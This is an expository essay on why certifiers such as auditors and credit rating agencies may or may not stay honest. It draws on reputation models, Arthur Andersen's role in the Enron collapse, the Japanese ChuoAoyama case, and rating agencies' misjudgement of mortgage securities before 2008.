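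Competition between certifiers can make them more truthful, depending on how many certificates a seller can hold. If each seller can get only one, good sellers choose the more accurate certifier, and bad sellers follow because they want to be mistaken for good ones. If sellers can get several, Bouvard and Levy find that each certifier wants to be less accurate than a monopolist would, because two precise tests together would scare off too many bad sellers.

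To counter a private reputation for leniency, the certifier would have to publish what its clients learn about it, including preliminary verdicts, any changes made after the client responded, and a record of each client's attestations and later outcomes. *Preliminary Credit Ratings and Contact Disclosure* (Ronchetti, 2017) examines a partial precedent, a European rule that makes rating agencies disclose when an issuer has asked for an initial review. Such disclosures can narrow the gap between what clients and readers know but not close it, because the client still knows its own product best.

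A public record helps less with the problem that Bouvard and Levy describe, because bad sellers can read it too and may be encouraged by the mistakes it shows. In their model, outsiders can't see the certifier lower its precision, for example by adjusting its methods, so the certifier would also have to publish its methods and every change to them.

### Being harsh to avoid looking biased

Once readers suspect that certifiers favour their clients, an honest certifier may have to worry about how even a deserved pass will look. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed that this kind of worry can destroy all the value of an expert's advice. It uses the example of a car mechanic, which *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) explains step by step.

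Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. New customers know what the mechanic recommended in the past, but not whether those cars needed it. The right repair is worth $100 to a customer, and the wrong one costs $300. A dishonest mechanic is right half the time by luck, so his customers lose $100 on average. Customers will therefore avoid any mechanic they think is more likely to be dishonest than honest.

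Suppose customers initially think there is a 10% chance that a mechanic is dishonest. An honest mechanic recommends a new engine half as often as a dishonest one, so each consecutive engine recommendation doubles the odds of dishonesty. After three, the probability is 47%, and a fourth would raise it to 64% and end the business. If the next car needs an engine, an honest mechanic who cares enough about future customers will recommend a tune-up instead. This clears the mechanic's name, because a dishonest mechanic would never recommend a tune-up, but the customer leaves with a broken engine.

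But customers know that after recommending three engine replacements, even an honest mechanic will recommend a tune-up whatever the car needs, so nobody comes at that point. A third replacement would therefore end the business, and the honest mechanic will avoid recommending it. The same reasoning then applies to the second replacement and the first, until no customer comes at all. If customers did not suspect dishonesty, the same mechanic could give honest advice forever.

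When a certifier is suspected of going easy on clients, a pass looks like more leniency. After a run of good products, it may fail the next one just to show that it is willing to. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) found something similar in a model of unsolicited ratings, which agencies publish without a request from the issuer. Unfavourable ratings of this kind improve an agency's reputation because they show investors that it resists the temptation to inflate. They also let the agency charge higher fees, because issuers learn that refusing to buy a rating can lead to an unfavourable one, so what investors admire as toughness could be a threat to issuers.

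The complete collapse in the mechanic's case depends on fairly special conditions. Ely and colleagues stress that customers must be free to stay away, and that any behaviour good enough to attract them must risk looking bad. The collapse also doesn't occur if customers think the mechanic is likely enough to be honest whatever the consequences. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is avoidable when everyone has long-run interests. Large investors who use the same agency for decades have such interests, and could keep using it through a run of good ratings to learn more. A law that requires a certificate would also keep clients coming, though it wouldn't stop the certifier from failing a sound product to protect its reputation.

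The certifier's best defence is to publish the grounds for each verdict, not just a tally of passes and failures. A mechanic could keep the old engines and let people inspect them. A certifier that can't show the evidence could at least set its pass mark in advance and publish each product's score. Four passes in a row look much less suspicious if all four scores were well above the mark, provided readers believe the scores.

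### When no rival can catch up

A very good name also protects a certifier from competition. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, argues that this protection leads dominant certifiers to reduce their effort, but not so much that readers leave. A rival needs years to build a record that anyone trusts. Readers who switch have to learn a new rating scale and risk choosing a worse certifier, and the companies being certified have to give sensitive information to an unfamiliar one. Managers also stay because they get little blame for relying on the most famous name.

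If switching certifiers would cost a bank $5 million, the bank will put up with almost $5 million of extra losses from its certifier's carelessness, and a certifier that knows this can save money by being careless up to that point. Readers are also slow to punish a failure that might have been an honest mistake or the result of false information from the client.

Barnett calls it a paradox that barriers to entry let certifiers be lax but also protect the price premium that, in Klein and Leffler's argument, keeps them honest. Opening the market to many new certifiers could therefore make certification less honest.

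As evidence, Barnett notes that no new firm had entered the top tier of auditing since the Enron scandal, and that the bond-rating market had seen no meaningful entry since the 2008 crisis. This shows that famous certifiers can survive very public failures in their industry, but not that they had been cutting back on effort. The ambiguity that protects a careless certifier also makes the theory hard to test. A more direct example is Truste, which gave websites a privacy seal. According to Barnett, it evaluated the sites' stated privacy policies but not whether the sites followed them.

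Barnett's preferred way to restrain certifiers is to organise them as nonprofits, whose managers can't simply pocket what they save by testing less. Many leading certifiers of consumer and industrial goods have been nonprofits, and Barnett thinks that such certifiers fail less often. But the form is no guarantee, since Barnett's examples of certifiers accused of laxity or self-dealing include the Better Business Bureau, which is a nonprofit.

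A certifier would have to publish what it did as well as what it concluded for readers to notice slack. It would list the tests it ran, the number of samples, the hours its staff spent, and any checks it had dropped since the year before. Truste's readers would have learned a lot from one sentence saying that nobody had checked whether the sites kept their promises. Using the same format as other certifiers would also help, because it makes switching easier. Hours are a crude measure of care, and a certifier could pad them, but a sharp fall from one year to the next would give readers something to ask about.

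## Why did Arthur Andersen's reputation not protect Enron's investors?

Arthur Andersen seemed to have good reason to be a careful certifier. The accounting firm was 89 years old in 2002, audited about 2,300 companies and was one of the best-known firms in its profession. Its clients included Enron, a Houston energy trader worth about $80 billion at its peak. On 8 November 2001, Enron cut the profits it had reported since 1997 by $586 million, or 20%. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

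*Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), a set of course readings, includes findings by a special committee of Enron's board under William Powers, letters from Andersen's lawyers, and an essay by the law professor Jeffrey Gordon. Gordon recalls an analyst calling Enron a "faith" stock, because outsiders knew they did not understand its finances. Andersen had certified that Enron's accounts fairly presented those finances, and Gordon thinks this was the only compelling reason for investors not to assume the worst.

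### What Andersen knew

Enron did a lot of business with two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, run by its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Fastow therefore had a personal interest on both sides of each deal. LJM2's most lucrative deals involved vehicles called Raptors, which on paper protected Enron against losses on its investments. But the Raptors relied on Enron's own stock to cover those losses, so they might be unable to pay if the stock fell along with the investments. In 2000 the Raptors added about $500 million to Enron's revenue, and nearly all of it counted as profit.

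Enron's directors relied on Andersen's name almost as much as outsiders did. Several told the Powers committee that they had expected Andersen's review of the LJM deals to be a safeguard. When they considered the first Raptor, they saw a list of its risks with "accounting scrutiny" at the top, along with the reassurance that Enron's chief accounting officer and Andersen had reviewed the transaction. Andersen had also helped work out the accounting. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), it earned $5.7 million for such advice on the partnerships and then audited the results.

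Andersen knew this was a risky area. The exhibits in *Senate Hearing 107-511* include presentations that it gave to Enron's audit committee in May 1999 and May 2000, both listing high-priority risks in the company's financial reporting. At the May 2000 meeting, an Andersen representative said these risks included deals with related parties, such as Fastow's partnerships.

On 5 February 2001, people at Andersen met to discuss serious concerns about LJM. They reportedly decided to suggest that Enron's board set up a special committee to check whether the deals were fair, or that Enron adopt other controls such as competitive bidding. A week later David Duncan, the lead partner on the Enron account, and another partner who had been at that meeting attended a meeting of Enron's audit committee. According to the minutes, Duncan reported that Andersen had found "no material weaknesses" and would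 give an opinion without reservations on internal controls. The directors apparently also asked the auditors, without Enron's managers in the room, whether anything worried them. The Powers committee found no evidence that either partner mentioned the concerns discussed the week before.

It could not find out why, because Andersen did not let its staff give interviews. The records show that partners were worried, but not that they believed the accounts were false. Later in 2001 the law firm Vinson & Elkins questioned two Andersen partners on Enron's behalf. It reported that Enron and Andersen both acknowledged the Raptor accounting was "creative and aggressive", but that nobody had reason to think it technically wrong. The partners may have compromised their judgement for fees, or persuaded themselves that a clever reading of the rules was good enough. Having an important client makes both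 more likely, but the inequalities above describe only the first.

Regular public inspection of audit files began only after 2002, so investors could not have learned any of this. They had Andersen's opinion but not the roughly 4,800 files and reports in its central records on Enron.

### The shredding and the trial

On 9 October 2001 Nancy Temple, one of Andersen's in-house lawyers, wrote in her notes that "some SEC investigation is highly probable". Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen for Destroying Documents* reports that Temple and a senior partner then repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, which required them to destroy papers that did not belong in the permanent file. By Andersen's account, its Enron team in Houston did most of the shredding in the week after 23 October. The SEC served a subpoena on 8 November. The next day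 Duncan's secretary sent an email with the words "No more shredding", according to Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory Too Little Too Late*.

Andersen itself reported the shredding to the authorities. Its lawyers argued that a few people in Houston had done nearly all of it without senior management's knowledge, and on 13 March 2002 they warned the Justice Department that criminal charges could destroy the firm. The next day, the department made public its indictment of the firm for obstruction of justice. Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction in April but later withdrew the plea. A jury convicted Andersen that year, and the firm stopped auditing public companies.

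The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the judge had not properly told the jury what the crime consisted of. According to legal experts cited by The New York Times, the ruling did not settle whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. That December the Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Andersen, LLP* (2005), sent the case back so that the government could move to dismiss it, but the firm did not recover.

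Arthur Andersen collapsed because it was charged with destroying documents, and no jury ever decided whether its opinion on Enron's accounts was dishonest. Its collapse is therefore weaker evidence than people often claim that a certifier cannot survive losing its reputation.

### A small client for the firm and a huge one for its partners

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting. Prosecutors described Enron as Andersen's largest account, according to K&L Gates' *United States v. Arthur Andersen, LLP*, but it brought in less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's argument about client share, Andersen should have been willing to lose Enron as a client unless it thought the chance of exposure was below 1%, or below 4% if exposure would lose it only a quarter of its business.

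I find it hard to believe that Andersen's partners, who had met to discuss their serious concerns, would have put the chance of exposure at one in a hundred. Perhaps the risk looked small for a time, since the Powers committee noted that analysts and investors generally ignored Fastow's conflict of interest while the stock market was rising. But the Raptors depended on the price of Enron's stock, which fell for most of 2001, and Enron was one of the most closely watched companies in the country.

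Andersen's partners had reason to expect that exposure would do the firm little harm. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, note that Andersen had already been through scandals over its audits of Waste Management, Sunbeam and the Baptist Foundation of Arizona. The SEC fined it $7 million over Waste Management, which was unprecedented at the time but equal to only seven weeks of Enron's fees. Lawsuits over Sunbeam and the Baptist Foundation cost it $110 million and $217 million. Andersen lost some clients in 2000 and early 2001 but kept most of its business. But the SEC had also put the firm under a permanent injunction against further violations, so a cautious partner might have expected the next scandal to do far more harm than the last.

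The incentives of the partners who had to make the decision mostly explain why Andersen's reputation did not protect investors. Gordon points out that Enron was a fairly small client for the firm, but the largest for its Houston office and perhaps the only significant one for the partners who ran the account. Those partners' pay apparently depended significantly on their client billings.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 partners who each expect to earn $500,000 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, each partner's future income is worth $4.5 million today. One partner earns half of this income from a single client, who will leave unless the partner approves false accounts. Refusing would cost the partner $2.25 million. Approving the accounts carries a 10% chance of destroying the firm, which costs the partner $450,000 on average, so the partner is better off approving them. The other 999 partners,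 who have no say in the decision, together lose about $450 million on average.

If the partners instead shared all profits equally, and the client brought in 1% of them, refusing would cost the same partner only $45,000. The firm, the client and the chance of exposure are the same in both cases, but now the partner is much better off refusing.

Consulting probably made the pressure worse. Gordon argues that a company can't easily threaten to fire its auditor, because it has to disclose the firing and investors will want to know why. But it can withhold a consulting contract without telling anyone, so Enron could have quietly taken away about half of the $52 million it paid Andersen. Gordon also suspects that accountants who help clients with tax planning get used to seeing rules as obstacles to work around, and come to see accounting rules the same way. Both points are plausible, but they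 concern incentives and habits, and don't show that Enron ever threatened to withhold consulting work.

A firm can protect its reputation from its own partners by giving the final decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the client. Gordon suggests having an internal inspector review important judgements, or moving partners between offices, and found no sign that Andersen did either. The Houston office could apparently reject accounting judgements from headquarters in Chicago with impunity. This seems to be the most serious failure, because headquarters had reason to protect the whole firm's future. In March 2002, the day before the indictment, Andersen's lawyers promised more central control over audit teams.

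### Did investors care about Andersen's name?

If investors value an auditor's reputation, a scandal at one client should lower the share prices of the auditor's other clients, because their accounts now look less reliable. Researchers test this with event studies, which measure how far a group of shares moved on certain dates beyond what the movement of the overall market would explain.

In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) studied the share returns of Andersen's other clients around several dates in the scandal. In the three days after Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded a significant number of documents, these returns were negative and statistically significant. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of Andersen's audits.

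But the price of oil also fell sharply at that time. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, compared Andersen's clients with those of the other four big firms and found that the two groups had different mixes of industries. The oil price and the mix of industries together explained why Andersen's clients did worse. They also explained why clients of its Houston office did worse than its clients elsewhere, since companies in Houston tend to sell oil. Evidence from two other dates in the scandal gave little support to the idea that investors were reacting to Andersen's reputation.

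Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, studied the indictment instead, and Skinner and Srinivasan's review counts their results as evidence of negative returns for Andersen's clients. But the indictment is hard to interpret. It meant that clients might soon have to pay for a new auditor, and that shareholders might lose a kind of insurance, the ability to sue a wealthy auditor over a bad audit. Share prices could have fallen for either reason even if investors thought Andersen's work was as good as ever.

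Andersen's clients were slow to leave. Barton's *Who Cares About Auditor Reputation?* (2005) found that 95% of the companies that left Andersen did so after the indictment. Some were presumably waiting to finish that year's audit, but few had left during the more than three months of scandal before the indictment. An earlier British study by Lennox found that clients generally did not drop their auditors after audit failures between 1987 and 1994.

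### Scandals where shareholders could rarely sue

The effect of an auditor's reputation is easier to isolate in countries that protect auditors from lawsuits, because auditors there provide investors with little insurance. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, studied the German branch of KPMG after an accounting scandal at its client ComROAD. German law set fairly low caps on the damages auditors had to pay. The shares of KPMG's other clients fell significantly on two of the three dates studied, and on the three combined.

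An unusual number of clients also left KPMG that year, mostly smaller companies that, like ComROAD, had recently gone public. They may have needed a more trusted auditor to reassure investors. But as Skinner and Srinivasan point out, KPMG may equally have dropped the clients most likely to embarrass it again.

Their own study concerns ChuoAoyama, the affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Japan, where investors hardly ever sued auditors. In 2005 the cosmetics company Kanebo revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. That September prosecutors arrested four of ChuoAoyama's auditors, who later admitted their part in the fraud. In May 2006 the Japanese regulator suspended most of the firm's work for two months, starting in July.

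ChuoAoyama had 469 listed clients before the suspension. A year later, ChuoAoyama and the two firms that PwC formed from it had 362 in total. Nearly 24% of clients had switched to an auditor outside the group, compared with about 1% at the other big firms. Companies were more likely to leave if they were larger or had a high market value relative to their assets, and less likely if their chairman or president was a major shareholder. This is roughly what we would expect if the companies that most needed to convince outside investors cared most about their auditor's reputation.

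Skinner and Srinivasan also checked whether clients had merely followed their usual auditors to a new employer. Japanese partners sign audit reports by name, and none of the companies that left the group in 2006 had the same partner sign before and after. This makes the Japanese case better evidence than the German one. ChuoAoyama was also trying to keep its clients, so it probably did not push the larger ones out.

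The suspension makes the departures harder to interpret, because it pushed clients to find a temporary auditor, and some may have stayed with the new one for convenience. Skinner and Srinivasan read the explanations that 40 departing companies had filed and found either no reason or a stock phrase about the suspension. Across eleven dates in the scandal, shares in ChuoAoyama's clients lost only about 0.15% a day relative to the market, which is close to what chance alone could produce. However, the news came out over almost two years, and such gradual losses are hard to detect with an event study.

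### A penalty that comes after the damage

These studies give fairly good evidence that an auditor can lose business when its failures become public. They give much less evidence about whether the prospect of that loss keeps auditors honest, because they all start with an audit that had already failed. They miss cases where an auditor refused a client out of fear for the firm's name, since no scandal followed. Reynolds and Francis's finding that offices were not more lenient with their big clients is closer to a test of deterrence, though it too has the gaps described earlier.

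A penalty deters auditors only if it looks likely and large when they sign. ChuoAoyama's auditors had little reason to expect such a penalty. Their firm or its predecessor had been involved in three earlier accounting scandals and carried on. Even after the Kanebo affair, the firm lost almost no clients at first. It had 471 listed clients in the fiscal year before the arrests and 469 in the year of the arrests. In 2006, 155 clients left for good, including those that moved to PwC's new firm, and 145 of them left after the regulator announced ChuoAoyama's suspension. Clients seem to have needed an official sanction, and perhaps some prompting to look for another auditor, before they acted on what newspapers had been reporting for a year.

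The loss of about 24% of clients gives a rough value for L, the fraction of business that exposure destroys. The SEC charged auditors in 17% of misreporting cases, so a firm that goes along with a client's misreporting can expect to lose about 4% of its future profit (0.24 × 0.17). It therefore does better to refuse any client worth less than that. Enron was worth well under 4% to Andersen as a whole, but not to the partners who ran its account.

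The penalty also fell mostly on people who had nothing to do with the decision. In their letter to the Justice Department, Andersen's lawyers wrote that more than 99% of the firm's 28,000 partners and employees had no involvement in the events at issue. These people had a strong reason to want Enron's accounts audited honestly, but most of them had no say in the audit and could not see the files, so the evidence was nearly as hidden from them as it was from investors.

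Partners can also keep some of their clients when their firm collapses. Blouin, Grein and Rountree studied 407 former Andersen clients and found that those with higher switching costs were more likely to follow their old audit team to its new firm. Clients also stayed with their partners in Japan in 2007, when PwC closed what remained of ChuoAoyama after another client's scandal. At the rival firms that took over its clients, between 27% and 53% of the companies for which there were records still had one of their old partners signing the audit. Most of these partners had probably done nothing wrong, and ending their careers would have been unfair. But the chance of keeping clients means that even the firm's collapse threatens a partner less than it seems to.

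An investor deciding how far to trust a firm's name would therefore learn more from its internal rules than from its size or age. It would help to know how the firm pays the partner who signs, what share of that pay comes from the client, and whether a colleague with no stake in the client can stop the partner from signing. Enron's investors saw Arthur Andersen's name on the audit opinion but had none of this information.

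## Why did established rating agencies misjudge mortgage securities before 2008?

Enron's investors relied on credit rating agencies as well as Arthur Andersen. These agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Jeon and Lovo recount that the three largest, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, still rated Enron a fairly safe borrower a few days before it went bankrupt. All three stayed in business, and over the next few years they gave their top rating to tens of thousands of securities backed by American home loans. By 2010, they had downgraded most of those from 2006 and 2007 to junk.

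The failure was too large to be explained by one office's dependence on one huge client. Economists still disagree about whether the agencies knowingly sacrificed their reputations for profit or simply miscalculated the risks.

### From home loans to triple-A securities

A bank can sell its mortgage loans to a company that exists only to hold them. That company pays for the loans by selling securities to investors, who then receive the homeowners' monthly payments. The securities come in layers, or tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order.

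Suppose the loans are worth $100 million, and the company sells a junior tranche of $5 million, a mezzanine tranche of $15 million and a senior tranche of $80 million. If homeowners fail to repay $3 million, the junior investors bear the whole loss. If they fail to repay $12 million, the junior investors lose all $5 million, the mezzanine investors lose $7 million, and the senior investors lose nothing. The senior tranche pays the least interest because it is the safest, so the bank arranging the deal wants to make it as large as possible. But the other tranches have to be large enough to convince investors that the senior one is safe, as Hunt (2009) explains in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*. The agencies used their ratings to tell investors whether the other tranches were large enough.

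Mezzanine tranches were harder to sell, so banks pooled them from many deals and sliced the pool again. This produced a new senior tranche that could also get a top rating. Securities made this way are called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and some banks made CDOs out of other CDOs.

Triple-A, the top rating, meant that a security was in the class least likely to default. According to Hunt, the agencies presented ratings mainly as a ranking of credit risk, and as meaning the same for new products as for traditional bonds. An investor could therefore expect a triple-A slice of a CDO to be about as safe as a triple-A company's bonds. About 60% of structured products (pooled and sliced securities) were rated triple-A, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues.

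Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s, partly because photocopiers had made it easy to read a rating book without buying it. Before the crisis they earned up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for a CDO, according to *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011).

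An agency was typically paid only if it issued the rating, and it had few potential clients. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, cite an SEC sample in which 11 banks arranged 92% of the CDOs built on subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit), an average of about 8% each. If such CDOs had been an agency's only business, then under the rule s ≤ q, refusing an average client would have made financial sense only if the agency put the chance of exposure at 8% or more.

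Investors could do little to check the ratings of mortgage securities. *Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) points out that all of a company's assets normally back its bonds, so analysts can compare a bond's rating with the company's published accounts. Only a particular pool of loans backed a mortgage security, which the prospectus often described in very general terms. The agencies published their criteria for rating subprime securities, but investors could not judge how well the rating models worked. Agency staff also adjusted the models' results by hand and, according to an SEC report that Elamin cites, did not document their reasons.

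### The downgrades

House prices peaked in 2006, and by January 2007 nearly 10% of subprime loans were behind on payments. According to the Senate subcommittee's full report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities in the first week of July 2007, almost as many as in an average month that spring. On 10 July Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities, and two days later S&P downgraded 498.

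By February 2010, 93% of the subprime securities issued in 2006 and originally rated triple-A were junk, as were 91% of those from 2007, but only 11% of those from 2004. Securities from 2007 backed by fixed-rate loans to borrowers with good credit did just as badly, with 92% of the triple-A ones reduced to junk, compared with 3% of those from 2004.

The US government also set up a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain what had happened. According to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, the commission heard at one hearing that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and that 83% later lost them. Moody's issued more than 30 such ratings every working day that year, while only four American companies held one at the time of the hearing. The commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", as quoted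 in Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, but four members filed dissenting views.

A downgrade is a change of opinion rather than a missed payment, so these percentages don't measure investors' losses. But defaults rose too. *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?* (Löffler, 2011) reports that 1.03% of structured deals with investment-grade ratings defaulted in 2008, about fifty times the yearly average from 1981 to 2006.

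### Building a name and spending it

After the crash, critics accused the agencies of being deliberately lax. The agencies replied that laxity would have put their reputation at too much risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) built a model to test that defence in *Rating the raters*.

The rating agency in the model earns fees for rating complex products and has other income, for example from rating ordinary bonds. It earns nothing from a complex product to which it gives a bad rating, because nobody buys the product. In the basic version of the model, good products always pay and bad ones always default, so a default reveals that a top rating was false, and the agency loses both kinds of income.

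The other income keeps the agency honest because the agency could lose it but can't increase it by lying. Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year from bonds and $20 million from rating complex products honestly. Lax ratings would triple its income from complex products, a gain of $40 million. Suppose also that each year of lax ratings carries a 10% chance of ending the whole business, since real mortgage securities take longer to go wrong than the ones in the model. At a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring costs, the bribe inequality implies that the agency should resist any temptation up to 0.9 times its honest yearly income, or $108 million. The $40 million gain is below that limit, so the agency stays honest.

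If the market for complex products grows tenfold, the agency's honest income rises to $300 million and its limit to $270 million. But the gain from being lax rises to $400 million, so the agency is better off lying. In this example, lying becomes the better choice once complex products bring in more than 45% of honest income. At Moody's, income from structured products overtook income from traditional ratings in 2005 and stayed ahead through 2007, according to Löffler.

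The agency's reputation also changes over time in the model. Reputation is the probability investors assign to the agency being committed to always rating truthfully, and a higher reputation lets the agency charge more for a top rating. An uncommitted agency can raise its reputation by turning down bad products. Suppose half of all products are bad, and investors expect an uncommitted agency to let half of the bad ones through. Investors then expect a committed agency to turn down 50% of products and an uncommitted one 25%, so each refusal doubles the odds they give to the agency being committed.

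If an agency's reputation starts at 50%, the first refusal raises it to 67%, but the fifth raises it only from 94% to 97%. By then the agency can charge almost as much as it ever will, so each refusal costs it a large fee and does little to raise future fees. Mathis and colleagues found that when complex products are a major source of income, the agency is bound to be too lax some of the time, and inflates every rating once its reputation is good enough. Bolton and colleagues describe this as a reputation cycle, in which the agency builds its reputation with accurate ratings and then exploits it by selling inflated ones. Readers who trust only agencies with excellent records may therefore trust them when they have the most to gain from lying.

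Mathis and colleagues showed that, other things being equal, the three main agencies rated a growing share of subprime securities triple-A over eight years. The model predicts this, but agencies that honestly believed house prices would keep rising might have done the same.

Elamin objects that the model credits reputation for honesty that depends on verification. The basic version assumes that investors always find out whether a rating was true, and when Mathis and colleagues drop that assumption, the agency always lies. Elamin's own model leaves out reputation for honesty and includes only an agency that may lose future business. In that model, a patient enough agency can be fully honest if there is any fixed chance that its ratings will be verified. If nobody can ever verify them, the agency never fully reveals what it knows, however much it values the future.

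Elamin also doubts that agencies risked their bond income. After the crisis, Moody's income from structured products fell steeply, but its other rating income dipped only slightly and soon grew again. If the bond income in the example above is safe, the $40 million gain exceeds the $18 million limit, so the agency is lax even while the market for complex products is small.

### No name to lose

Hunt argues that an agency can't have a valuable reputation for rating a type of product it has never rated before, so it has little to lose by rating a new one badly. A failure might damage its reputation in other markets, but if the new product sells in large enough volumes, the fees will outweigh the damage. Investors may still be sensible to rely on ratings of new products, even knowing that some will be bad, if the ratings are good on average.

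Whether mortgage securities were new depends on how one defines the product. Banks had been selling tranches of home loans since the 1980s, and Löffler's figures show that only 0.02% of investment-grade structured deals defaulted in an average year, compared with 0.10% of investment-grade corporate bonds. But subprime securities became important only after 2000, and the structured market had its first crisis in 2007, so the long record available to investors mostly covered safer loans in easier times.

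### Trusting investors and choosy issuers

Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors, perhaps pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments turn out, take every rating at face value. Sophisticated investors recognize an inflated rating and refuse to pay extra for it, but trusting investors pay the full price, and the agency receives part of that money through its fee.

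In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency lies when its fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation. Suppose the fee is $750,000. If there is a 10% chance that the product defaults and exposes the lie, the agency stays honest as long as its reputation is worth at least $7.5 million. In a boom, when defaults are rare and the chance is perhaps 1%, its reputation has to be worth at least $75 million to keep it honest. Booms also bring in more trusting investors, which raises the fee. Ratings should therefore be most inflated at the peak of a boom, and Bolton and colleagues cite research by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery showing that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the boom before 2008.

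Published ratings can be inflated even if no agency lies. Because issuers paid only for the ratings they published, a bank could ask several agencies for an opinion and publish the best one. Suppose each agency judges a product correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A bank with a bad product has a 20% chance of getting a good rating from one agency, 36% from at least one of two, and 49% from at least one of three. If the product is simple enough for each agency to be right 98% of the time, the agencies mostly agree, and asking all three gives only a 6% chance. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) uses a model of this kind to argue that the growing complexity of the products could have caused the inflation.

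A president of Moody's admitted that there was a lot of rating shopping, and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it. But Jeon and Lovo think the practice was not pervasive. They cite a study of CDOs by Benmelech and Dlugosz, which found that more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. The study also found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if the issuer had hidden worse ratings.

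### Could it have been an honest mistake?

CDO ratings were extremely sensitive to the assumed correlation between defaults. Suppose a CDO contains ten mezzanine tranches, each with a 10% chance of defaulting, and its senior investors lose money only if at least five of them default. If the defaults are independent, the senior investors have about a 1 in 600 chance of losing money.

Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a national fall in house prices. Each tranche has a 70% chance of defaulting if prices fall and about a 3% chance if they don't. Each tranche still has a 10% chance of defaulting overall, but the senior investors now have almost a 1 in 10 chance of losing money. An analyst who estimated every tranche's risk correctly but assumed that defaults were independent could underestimate the senior investors' risk nearly sixtyfold.

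The agencies had little data on how subprime mortgages performed in a housing downturn, because the last one in the United States had ended in 1991, before subprime lending took off. Jeon and Lovo report that Fitch's model in 2007 assumed constantly rising house prices and would have broken down if they fell by 2%. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that its historical data and assumptions had significantly underestimated how bad things could get. *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010), by the former head of Moody's monitoring of these securities, likewise said that Moody's had believed in early 2007 that the securities had enough protection against losses. Both men had an obvious interest in saying so, but the model errors were real.

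Griffin and Tang's study of the agencies' adjustments helps distinguish honest error from leniency. Bolton and colleagues describe it as finding that the agencies often changed a model's result before assigning a rating, and that the changes tended to raise it. A bad model can't explain this tendency, because the agencies' staff made the changes. Griffin and Tang also found that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If staff had made the adjustments in good faith, believing that the model was too harsh on certain deals, those deals should have held up about as well as the others.

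Bolton and colleagues also cite a study by He, Qian and Strahan, which found that agencies rated large issuers' products more favourably. Limited data does not easily explain this difference, although large issuers might have had better products.

Some staff had doubts. One analyst worried that a rating captured less than half of a deal's risk, but added that the agency would rate a deal even if it "could be structured by cows". According to the Senate subcommittee, emails also show that staff knew some ratings would not hold and delayed tougher criteria to protect market share. Investigators publish the most damning emails, and other emails give a different impression. A few days after the first mass downgrades, Ian Bell, who ran S&P's structured ratings in Europe, wrote to colleagues that he had never seen a more ethical organisation. He thought arrogance would be the cause if S&P ever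 had an "Arthur Andersen event".

Bad models probably account for much of the damage, since even securities made from the safest loans collapsed. The adjustments suggest that leniency added to it. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because an agency that earns more from an optimistic model has little reason to look for mistakes in it.

### Ratings that were worth buying even if wrong

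Both explanations assume that investors bought ratings for the information in them. Partnoy proposed a rival view in 1999, that agencies mainly sell regulatory licences. Since 1936, US regulators had required the bonds held by national banks to have investment-grade ratings, and from 1975 the SEC decided which agencies' ratings counted for its own rules. By the 2000s, international standards also used ratings to set how much capital a bank needed to absorb losses.

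Suppose a bank must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of lower-rated securities but only $1.60 for every $100 of triple-A ones, and each dollar of capital costs it an extra 10 cents a year. If the bank owns the $80 million senior tranche described earlier, a triple-A rating saves it about $512,000 a year, whether or not anyone believes the rating. That is almost four times the agency's one-off fee of $135,000.

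Some investors may even have preferred inflated ratings. Löffler notes that a fund manager allowed to buy only highly rated securities can earn more interest by choosing risky ones with inflated ratings. Such a manager has no wish to punish the agency, at least until the securities lose money.

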